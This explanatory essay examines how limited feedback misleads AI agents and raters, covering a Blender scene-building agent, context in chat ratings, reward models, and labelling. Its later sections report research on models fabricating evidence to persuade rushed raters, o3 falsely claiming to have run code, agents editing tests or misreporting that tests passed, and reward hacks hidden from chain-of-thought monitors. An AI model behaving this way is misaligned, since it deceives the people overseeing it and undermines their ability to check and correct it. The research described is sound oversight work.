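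Every run in groups A to C failed on collisions, although the agent regularly met the other three criteria. It also wrote its own functions for clearing the scene, importing models and setting up lights, and these closely resembled a human engineer's. A lack of basic programming skill therefore probably doesn't explain the failures. In group D, the early runs had only minor problems with size or position.

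### Two complaints that led in a circle

Group C's instructions required the agent to check for collisions against "all mesh objects in the scene". A mesh is a surface made of small polygons, and the ground is a mesh too. Three consecutive runs show the effects.

1. The agent included the ground in the collision check. A tree has to stand on the ground, so it touches the ground wherever the script puts it. The script rejected every position until it ran out of time, and the picture showed no trees or cars.
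2. The rater said that objects were missing. The agent rewrote the code for importing and placing them, and left the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars appeared, but there were overlaps.
3. The rater said that objects overlapped. The agent put every mesh back into the check, including the ground. Placement timed out again.

The ground must also have dropped out of the check in the second run, since placement finished. The agent's choices therefore come down to two settings:

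| | House in the check | House left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground in the check** | Trees and cars missing | Trees and cars missing |
| **Ground left out** | Correct scene | Trees and cars can overlap the house |

The agent went from the top left to the bottom right and back. The correct scene was one change away each time, but the agent changed both settings at once.

An agent that remembered both complaints would have known that checking everything fails and that leaving out both the house and the ground also fails. It could have escaped by trying the two remaining combinations. Wang and Wang report that the agent instead treated each comment as a separate correction. Part of the problem was therefore how the agent used the feedback, so a better display for the rater is not the only possible remedy.

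### Why an accurate comment can lead to the wrong fix

The table makes the search look easier than it was, because nothing in the picture pointed to the collision check. Trees can be missing from a picture because their files failed to load, the camera is pointing the wrong way, they are too small to see, or placement timed out.

Wang and Wang distinguish the code, what happens when it runs, and the picture that results. The rater sees only the picture, and many different faults can produce the same one. If c is the program, e(c) is what happens when it runs and r(e(c)) is the picture, then the rater's comment is

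k(r(e(c))).

Two programs that produce the same picture get the same comment, however careful or expert the rater is.

Suppose that 50% of scenes with missing trees have a loading failure, 30% have a badly aimed camera and 20% have a placement timeout. All three leave the trees out of the picture, so the comment "the trees are missing" doesn't change these odds. An agent that starts with the most likely cause will rewrite its loading code, even if that code works. If each scene has only one fault, a message that placement timed out would rule out the other two causes.

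Here the rater recognises the failure and describes it correctly, whereas with the hidden installation errors the rater scored a failure too highly. But the rater describes the failure as it appears in the picture, so the agent has to work out which line of code caused it.

A larger experiment on ordinary programming problems also shows how much the content of a comment matters. In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote all the reviewers' comments, including those on its own code. It solved 50.8% of the problems at the first attempt. Comments from a simulated novice, who knew only whether the code compiled, did not improve this. With results from an incomplete set of tests, GPT-4o solved 60.5%, and adding novice comments on those results raised this only to 60.8%. With comments from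 a simulated expert and no test results, it solved 82.3%.

The simulated expert had compared the model's code with a correct solution, so some of that gain may come from being told the answer. The same caution applies to group D, whose extra rule was the answer to the collision problem.

### How strong is the evidence?

Even if the runs were independent, ten failures out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. But runs in the same cycle shared a library, so they weren't independent. It is safer to treat each of groups A to C as one failed learning sequence and compare these three with the three successful sequences in group D. If the rule made no difference and three of the six sequences were going to succeed anyway, the chance of all three being in group D would be 1 in 20.

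Wang and Wang also allowed group D three cycles but stopped groups A to C after two. They don't report how many of group D's tests needed the third cycle. The circular pattern suggests that another cycle wouldn't have helped the other groups much, but nobody tested this.

Group C's instructions were also faulty, because an agent that followed them literally could not put a tree on the ground without registering a collision. For that group, the new rule corrected a bad instruction as well as supplying a diagnosis. The bad instruction can't be the whole explanation, because groups A and B failed without being told which meshes to check.

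Wang and Wang also don't explain how they scored runs whose pictures have no trees or cars. They count a collision failure in every run, but these pictures can't show trees or cars overlapping anything.

They acknowledge that the study had one rater, one task and one family of models. Another rater might have written "the trees may be getting stuck during placement", and a programmer might have guessed the cause from the picture.

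The most important limitation is that group D tested a change to the instructions, while the rater still saw only the picture. The agent could do the task once someone told it about the ground, but the experiment didn't test whether a rater with a better display would have found the problem, or whether the agent would have acted correctly on the rater's comment. A direct test would keep group C's instructions and number of cycles and vary only what the raters see. Some would get the picture alone, others would also get a notice of any timeout, and others a list of the objects responsible for each rejected position.

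### Letting the agent look for the cause

*Fly-by-Code* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) varied the evidence given to the agent. The agents write programs for a simulated flying robot with an arm and decide for themselves when a task is finished, so there is no human rater.

The researchers separate two problems. A missing outcome observation means the agent has no evidence of whether it succeeded, for example because the robot's camera doesn't show whether a hammer landed in a basket. An unresolved failure cause means the agent has evidence that it failed but not of why. If a cabinet door stays shut, the robot's grip may have slipped, or the robot may have pulled in the wrong direction or been too weak. In the Blender scenes, the rater could usually see the outcome, and the main missing information was the cause.

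The paper's solution is to have the agent write a second program after each attempt, just to gather evidence. This program can move the camera to a more useful view or run a physical test. In one task, an agent planned to carry 1.2 kg of bottles in a basket but didn't know the robot's weight limit. It tried lifting that load, the simulator rejected the lift, and the agent regrouped the bottles into loads of no more than 1.1 kg. The simulator resets before the next full attempt, so a failed test doesn't affect it.

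The main comparison used six tasks, with ten trials of each for every kind of feedback.

| Evidence available to the agent | Successful trials | False claims of completion | Model cost per trial | Model cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program output and the last camera image | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 25 | $9.6 | $30.4 |
| The same, plus a trace of each step with images | 29 of 60 (48.3%) | 19 | $9.4 | $19.5 |
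| Program output, the last image and evidence from a second program | 45 of 60 (75%) | 5 | $17.1 | $22.8 |

Gathering evidence beat reading traces by 27 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 10 to 43. Reading traces beat the basic feedback by 17 points, but this is less certain, with an interval of −1 to 34. All the agents could run their task program up to 11 times, but those that wrote a second program also got extra time to experiment in the simulator, which may explain some of their advantage. Reading traces cost the least per success.

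A detailed trace can still leave out the result. In one trial, the log recorded that the robot had reached its release position over the basket and opened its gripper. The images showed the open gripper and part of the basket's rim. The agent declared the task complete, but the hammer wasn't in the basket.

Lee and colleagues also gave some agents all the raw logs and full video from their attempts. On a cabinet-opening task, these agents succeeded in 20% to 50% of trials, at most half the rate of agents that gathered their own evidence. On the bottle-carrying task, two models succeeded in 0% and 20% of trials with the raw data, compared with 100% for both when they ran tests. Another model did benefit from the raw data. The recordings often didn't contain the answer, since a video of a failed lift plan doesn't show what load would have worked.

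The Blender agent could have run a similar test without the rater by printing the name of whatever blocked each placement. The output would have listed the ground many times.

### Showing the rater more than the picture

Wang and Wang suggest giving the rater more than the picture but less than the full source code, such as a summary of the run, a notice about timeouts or repeated collisions, or an overlay on the picture. They didn't test any of these, but we can work out from their example what each could contribute.

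From a timeout notice, the rater would learn that the script never placed the trees, which rules out a badly aimed camera. The rater still wouldn't know why placement failed. A summary could add that the script tried 400 positions and rejected them all for touching the ground. An overlay could colour every object in the collision check. The ground would be coloured in the first picture and the house would be plain in the second, so even a rater who can't program might notice both mistakes. But a designer would have to choose that overlay before knowing what the bug was.

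Some scene-building systems send this kind of information straight to the agent. *SceneAssistant* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Blender agent that receives automatic collision warnings, along with pictures marked with object names and coordinate axes. The software also lifts any object that has sunk below the ground. Without the warnings, the agent failed to fix some overlaps from the picture alone, though the paper gives only examples of this, not counts. For indoor scenes, *SpatialGrammar* (2026) reports that feedback from physical checks lowered the object collision rate from 13.6 to zero before the agent received any visual feedback. Adding visual feedback then raised a separate quality score from 0.87 to 0.90.

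These results suggest leaving collisions to software, which can calculate them, and asking people about things that are harder to compute, such as whether the garden looks natural. The rater would then have less to diagnose.

A run summary also has to come from a reliable source. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions, but the reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. One agent reported that all tests passed when the log showed no test run. A summary drawn from the log would avoid this problem, and could mark any claim of success that no recorded check supports.

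Automatic diagnoses can also be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, built an evaluator for robots that reports whether an action succeeded, the evidence for that judgment and the reason for any failure. They argue that a robot told only that it failed can try again but has no basis for trying something different. The evaluator judged 84 of 90 test cases correctly. In all six errors, it reported success when the robot had failed or was still working, so a rater who relied on it would have missed cases that needed attention.

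Extra displays also take time to read, and Wang and Wang's system was meant to save time. They use the term "feedback paradox" for the problem that easy comments on the picture don't lead to a fix, while comments that do lead to one require someone to inspect the code. A one-line timeout notice would add only a little reading time, unlike a full list of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people checking a web-browsing agent were overwhelmed by lists of its actions and still missed small, important errors.

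They then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each, and tested it with 12 people. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But they were barely more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the old. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6. The researchers suspect the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the increase.

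The same could happen with the Blender scenes. If a summary listed loading, lighting and rendering as done before it mentioned the timeout, a busy rater might stop reading too early. Putting the timeout first would take no extra work.

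## Chat answers rated without their context or evidence

People who rate a chatbot's answers often don't know who asked the question, or what the chatbot read and ran before answering. They can usually read the whole answer, though, whereas the rater of the Blender scenes never saw the code. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness suits many people but could be bad advice for someone with high blood pressure. A rater who doesn't know who asked has to imagine that person, and different raters may imagine different people.

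### Inventing a user for the rater

Underspecified questions are common. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use to compare language models. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking essential information, and a question could have several labels.

The researchers supplied the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Language models wrote the follow-ups and a range of plausible answers to each. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the original questions needed context, and these ended up with about nine follow-ups each. In a check, 251 people judged about 76% of the follow-ups important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each follow-up so that the answers together described one consistent user.

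Raters compared answers from pairs of chatbots under three conditions. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 examples, and five language models judged the full set. Agreement is the average share of votes that match the majority. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are below.

| Who had the context | Agreement among people | People preferred GPT-4o / Gemini / neither | Agreement among model raters | Model raters preferred GPT-4o / Gemini / neither |
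|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71% | 40% / 49% / 11% | 68% | 39% / 53% / 8% |
| Raters only | 75% | 41% / 51% / 9% | 78% | 54% / 46% / 0% |
| Raters and chatbots | 76% | 53% / 33% / 14% | 75% | 68% / 32% / 0% |

Context increased agreement among raters for all three pairs of chatbots. All the gains among model raters were statistically significant, but only one of the six gains among people was significant. In that comparison, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, agreement rose from 66% to 75% when everyone had the context. Three people who split two to one already score 67% on this measure, so there was limited room to improve.

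Malaviya and colleagues stress that context can reverse which chatbot wins, but giving it to human raters alone hardly changed the result. GPT-4o overtook Gemini only when the chatbots had the context too, which meant people were rating different answers. The reversal therefore mostly shows that GPT-4o made better use of the context. It also rests on small numbers, since GPT-4o lost by 33 examples to 40 without context and won by 48 to 30 with it. Model raters were more sensitive to context, and the winner changed in all three pairs of chatbots when only the raters received it.

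Raters also gave different reasons when they had context. They cited style, length and other surface qualities five to seven percentage points less often, and relevance or correctness more often. Some of this shift comes from how the reasons were counted, because "context adherence" counts as a reason about content and raters can't cite it without a context. Raters with context also had to check each answer against every follow-up before choosing a winner, which might have made their verdicts more consistent even if the follow-ups contained no useful information.

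Raters may agree on how well an answer suits an invented user with hypertension, but they still don't know what the real user wanted.

### Did the chatbot have the context?

In the first row of the table, neither the raters nor the chatbots knew anything about the user. Deployed chatbots often have a developer's instructions, the earlier conversation or notes about the user, and the rater may see none of it. Malaviya and colleagues didn't test this combination, but *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) tested something close to it with film recommendations.

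The responses came from 40 recorded conversations in which one person, the user, asked for a film and another played the recommender. The recommender had seen the whole conversation, but the raters saw all, part or none of what came before each response. They judged whether the response was relevant to the request and useful to the user. To judge usefulness, they also saw the user's next message. In a second phase, raters saw a substitute for the earlier conversation, such as a summary by GPT-4 or the first message in which the user stated a preference.

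| What the raters saw of the earlier conversation | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

These figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

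Raters who couldn't see the conversation gave more positive ratings. Siro and colleagues think this was because the raters had no grounds for marking a response down. If a user asks for a comedy and the recommender suggests a thriller, the suggestion looks fine to someone who hasn't seen the request. Training a chatbot on such ratings would do little to teach it to remember what users had said. Missing context could also lower ratings when an answer seems evasive only because the rater hasn't seen the developer's instructions.

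Agreement among these raters is also a poor guide to whether they knew enough. Raters who hadn't seen the conversation agreed fairly well with each other about usefulness, but their labels matched those of raters who had seen all of it only 15% of the time. Random choices among the three labels would match a third of the time. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they couldn't tell which group was right.

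The first request worked well as a substitute for the full conversation because users in this collection tended to keep one preference throughout. It would work badly if someone asked for a comedy and then remembered that a six-year-old would be watching.

If only the rater lacks the context, developers can show it to the rater. If the chatbot lacks it too, showing it only to the rater creates the fork-in-the-road problem, because the rater will reward the chatbot for suiting a user the chatbot knows nothing about. Across many users, the chatbot learns whichever answer scores best on average. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o's default answers already suited some users better than others. A model rated the answers as fitting Western, better-off and young or middle-aged users best, although its ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's (0.28 to 0.65).

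A chatbot in this position can ask a question or give an answer that covers the main possibilities, but raters have to be willing to reward either reply. If they compare single replies and prefer the more complete one, they will rate a question like "Do you have high blood pressure?" below three confident paragraphs about coffee.

### Teaching a reward model to use context

The same ambiguity affects the reward model's predictions. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the prediction in two steps, first working out the context and then judging which answer is better in that context.

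Let Δ be how much better one answer is than another for a prompt x, averaged over the contexts z in which someone might write that prompt. Let Δ_z be the same difference in one particular context, and let hats mark the reward model's estimates. Pitis and colleagues show that

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z | x) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| · |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The first sum measures mistakes in judging the answers once the context is known. The second measures mistakes about which contexts are likely.

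Suppose someone asks how antibiotics work and could get either a technical answer or a plain one. The technical answer is 2 points better for a pharmacy student and 4 points worse for a child. If half of the people who ask are students and half are children, the plain answer is better by 1 point on average. A reward model that scores both answers correctly for each group, but is based on a population that is 80% students, will put the technical answer ahead by 0.8 points. The whole 1.8-point error comes from overestimating the share of students.

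To test whether models can do the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two answers, but different contexts that reverse which answer is better. In one pair, a student wants an essay defending pineapple on pizza. The better answer covers vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. No rater can pick the better answer more than 50% of the time without seeing the context.

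GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when the context directly stated what mattered, and 75% of the time when the context was a story about the user's situation. A much smaller reward model that the researchers trained on such examples scored 98.5% and 96%, respectively. Its test questions came from the same source as its training data, which inflates those scores, but it also beat GPT-4 Turbo on a separate collection, 79% to 64%.

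Some models ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told the models that the ratings should be random, so a model that followed the instruction would match the recorded preferences about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo matched 49%, but Prometheus-2, a model built for judging answers, matched 88% in a collection similar to its training data. Developers who add a user's context to a model rater's prompt should check that changing the context changes the rating.

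Guessing the context is harder than using it. For each of 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers, GPT-4 invented a plausible context from the question and the two answers. Adding these contexts raised the trained reward model's accuracy only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, accuracy reached 91%, but a context written that way can reveal the choice.

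A user's earlier choices are a fairer source of clues. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo play five users with different tastes, inferred a profile of each from 32 choices, and tested the reward model on other questions. Average accuracy rose from 53% without a profile to 76% with the inferred profile, compared with 80% with the true one. Real people are probably less consistent than five users simulated by one model.

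### Evidence that the rater has no time to read

A rater can know who is asking and still be unable to tell whether the answer is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied raters who had the evidence but not enough time to use it. In one task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a story and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge the answer, but the story was about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) long and would take about a quarter of an hour to read. In a second task, programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

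The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF. They tried two reward models for the story questions. For the programs, the reward was whether each one passed its two simplest tests, which imitated the few easy tests people tend to write. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the share of correct ones barely changed. Among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

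On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and made arguments with fewer contradictions. Their programs became harder to read, so the programmers rating them relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

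This looks like deceptive inflation, as with the installer that hid its errors. But Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found a larger information gap than the paper describes. They report this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the ICLR Blogposts site.

The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the learner's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The learner received only about the first tenth of a typical story, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the models learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. If a learner can't find the right answer and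 its rater can't recognise it, training can improve only the argument.

In a follow-up experiment, the learner and the reward model were both given the full story. The experiment also used a newer language model that could read that much text and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something besides the missing text.

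Wen and colleagues said that they limited the information intentionally, because real raters also have limited information. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, since a busy person may well judge an argument without opening the source. It is less convincing for the learner, because developers who want correct answers have good reason to let it read the story.

The human results are still good evidence that people under time pressure accept well-argued wrong answers, but weak evidence, at least for the story questions, that ordinary RLHF makes a model produce such answers. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human ratings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has shown how much that mattered.

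A developer who uses a model in place of hurried human raters can have it read the story before rating, since a model can read in seconds what takes a person fifteen minutes.

### Claims about what the model did

A chatbot's answer may also describe the chatbot's own actions, which a rater would need to check against a record of what it ran. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model that OpenAI was preparing to release. The researchers tested o3 without a tool for running code, but it often told users that it had run some. In one conversation, it gave a number and said it had used a program to check that the number was prime. The number wasn't prime. When challenged, the model made up a copying mistake instead of admitting that it hadn't run a program. It told one user that it had run code on a laptop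 outside the chat.

A rater who sees only the conversation can't distinguish such a claim from a true one. A list of o3's available tools, or an empty log of tool calls, would have shown that the claim was false.

Transluce documented the behaviour but could only hypothesise about its causes because its researchers had no access to OpenAI's training process. Human raters may have rewarded the model for convincing claims of tool use because they couldn't check whether it had used a tool. Training on problems with checkable answers may also have rewarded correct results but not admissions that the model couldn't solve a problem. Finally, a model accustomed to having tools may continue to act as if it has them when they are unavailable.

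Another hypothesis is that o3 gave false accounts of its work because it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's system removed the private reasoning from earlier turns before o3 wrote its next reply. If a user asked how o3 had found a number, the model could see the number but not the reasoning that produced it, so it might have made up a plausible method. Researchers could test this by asking the same follow-up questions with the earlier reasoning restored. If the hypothesis is right, keeping the reasoning available will help more than having raters penalize false accounts.

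### Quotations that the rater can check

Developers were trying to give raters evidence before these studies. In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web through a text-only browser and save passages to cite in its answer. Raters saw these passages beside the answers they compared, so they could check a claim against its source without researching the whole topic. In 56% of comparisons, they preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

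The following year, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind described GopherCite, a system that supported each answer with a quotation from a web page or document and prevented the model from altering it. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When it skipped the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

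Exact quotation prevents a model from inventing a source, but the model still chooses what to quote. Suppose a model reads ten studies of a supplement, of which eight found no benefit and two found a small one. If it accurately quotes only the two, every claim will pass the check and the reader will still get the wrong impression. Nakano and colleagues warned that training could encourage this, because the model is rewarded for references that raters find convincing. Wen and colleagues' model similarly picked passages that favoured a wrong answer.

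The rater in this example needs the eight studies that the model left out. A list of every page the model opened would at least show the rater that they exist, and a second model could read them and quote the strongest evidence against the answer. Nakano and colleagues suggested a version of this in which models argue for and against a claim. This takes the rater longer, and it works only if someone searches material that contains the opposing evidence.

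Menick and colleagues point out that a quotation can support a false claim, because the source may be wrong. For example, an advertiser's page will support the claim that its supplement works. Raters who judge only whether the quotation supports the answer will reward the model for finding that page, so they also need to know where each quotation comes from.

### Rating an agent's transcript

For agents, the evidence is a transcript of the commands they ran and the results. A transcript can have dozens of steps, which few people can check carefully, and developers increasingly give it to another model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to look for cheating in transcripts of OpenAI's o3-mini working on programming tasks. The monitor could be far more effective when it read o3-mini's written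 reasoning as well as its actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, could serve as the monitor.

The reasoning helps because an action often has several explanations. If an agent edits a test file, it may be correcting a faulty test or removing one that its program can't pass. The log records the edit in both cases, but if the agent has written that the function is too hard and it will change the test instead, the monitor can tell which explanation applies.

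An agent's transcript contains a log of commands and results, which the computer records, and reasoning, which the agent writes. The agent can't change what a command returned by describing it differently, but training can change the agent's reasoning without changing its behaviour. A quotation falls between the two, because someone else wrote the words but the agent selected them.

A model's written reasoning can be a poor record of how it reached its answer, even before anyone rewards that reasoning. Anthropic gave reasoning models hints and checked whether the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning. Models often used a hint without saying so, and their reasoning was less faithful on average when the questions were harder. A rater who sees no sign of a shortcut in the reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model didn't take one.

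### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacks are ways to score well without doing the task properly. The run was not part of any released model.

During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the model kept taking them. Features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

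If the features track the number of shortcuts exactly, 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer telltale words about each shortcut. A developer who counted those words would have seen a large improvement even though the number of shortcuts had risen.

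Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good reason to blame the penalty rather than training in general, although the comparison is between two small runs.

A rater can cause the same problem without meaning to. Suppose a person gives a single score to an agent's reasoning and its finished program, and marks the agent down for a sentence about changing the test. The agent can avoid the penalty next time by leaving the test alone or by leaving out the sentence, which is often easier. If the rater can't detect the change without that sentence, both options get the same score. Baker and colleagues similarly found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning hid its intentions and continued to cheat after enough training.

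Developers can read an agent's reasoning without scoring it. One rater scores the program and the log without seeing the reasoning, while a separate reader checks the reasoning and reports to the engineers. If the agent has been changing tests, the engineers can make the test files read-only. This blocks the shortcut whether or not the agent writes about it, without penalizing its reasoning.

Another approach is to ask the model for a separate account of what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The training rewards the report for honesty alone, so admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the score for the main answer. The people or models who score these reports still need evidence to check them against, such as the tool log, or they will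 reward confessions that merely sound candid.

Even the separate reader can put some pressure on the reasoning. If engineers discard every training run in which the reader finds a planned shortcut and keep the first run that looks clean, they may select a model that cheats without writing down its plan. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every task, because the engineers choose among a few runs rather than millions of answers. They can reduce it further by repairing the task before they train again and by judging the new run with tests that don't depend on what the model wrote.

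## Labellers who do not know what a language model knows

The chatbot's raters in the last section lacked context or evidence. A labeller, meaning someone who writes or checks the answers a model trains on, can have both and still teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a training question asks when a minor Victorian architect was born, and the labeller looks up the correct date and writes it down. If the model often saw that date in pretraining, the initial stage when it learns to predict a huge body of text, the example teaches it to use what it has stored. If the model never saw the date, it can't work it out from the question, and the example can teach it to give precise dates without hesitating when it answers other questions.

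The labeller writes the same words in both cases and can't tell which lesson the model is getting.

### Correct answers that teach guessing

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2021 about imitation in general. A model that copies a better-informed person guesses confidently, as the learner did at the fork in the road. Gao stressed that if developers forget to give the model a relevant fact, it produces a fluent guess with no sign that anything was missing.

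The problem can arise even when the person and the model have identical information. In Gao's example, both can use a calculator with a little effort. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely bothers, and a model that is worse at arithmetic will copy that habit and get sums wrong. A model that is better at arithmetic than its demonstrator will use the calculator unnecessarily. Likewise, a model that knows more than its teacher will ask questions whose answers it already has. Gao considered these unnecessary steps less dangerous, though they waste effort and can make a model look less capable than it is.

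In 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots. According to The Decoder, his example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model did not store the answer, "Solo", in pretraining, then fine-tuning on it (training further on chosen examples) teaches the model to answer without knowing. He also described the reverse error, which teaches a model to withhold information. For instance, a labeller whose knowledge is out of date might write "I don't know" when asked who succeeded Joe Biden, although the model has the answer.

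Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and added that the training does little harm if the model only memorises the new question and answer, but is harmful if the model generalises from them, as the training intends.

One reader objected in the comments that fine-tuning might add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Another objection was that in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before it, and less than after RLHF. Another reader replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model. The tests compared whole training stages, and fine-tuning could reduce hallucination overall even if the examples with unfamiliar answers increase it. Testing this objection would require experiments that vary only those examples.

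### A small model with a larger model's labels

Schulman expected the same problem when one model writes another's training data, because a small model would copy answers that only the larger one knew. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of trivia questions. The researchers kept its correct answers as labels and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the small model on its own labels or on the larger model's, and tested it on 17,524 new questions. These are the average results over one to five passes through the training data:

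| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The larger model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Wee and Baghdadi report that wrong answers rose by 125%, the average of the five separate increases. But the larger model's labels made the small model answer more often, and right and wrong answers each rose by about 787. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is greater when checking a drug dose than when preparing for a pub quiz.

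The larger model knew more, so its labels also included fewer "I don't know" answers. The small model may have learned from this only to abstain less often, regardless of which questions had those labels. Wee and Baghdadi didn't train the larger model on the smaller one's labels, which would have tested whether the larger model learned to withhold answers.

### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of new facts directly. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions from a public database. To find out what the model knew, they gave it each question with ten sets of worked examples. For each set, they took its most likely answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36%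 of the facts.

They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. With training stopped at that point, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training set, and the unknown facts had clearly lowered its performance.

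A simple equation fits the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. Once the model has learned the known half, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4%.

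In another experiment, each training set contained only one kind of fact. The last two columns below show accuracy on test facts that the original model always answered correctly.

| Original model's answers to the training questions | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
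| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The bottom row shows that fine-tuning added the missing facts, but the model then got nearly half of the well-known test facts wrong.

This is a different harm from the one described by Schulman, who was worried about a model that answers when it should abstain. In these experiments every training example had an answer, so all the models learned to answer everything, and Gekhman and colleagues used lower accuracy as a sign of hallucination. The results show that new facts can interfere with old ones, but they can't show whether new facts also make a model more likely to guess.

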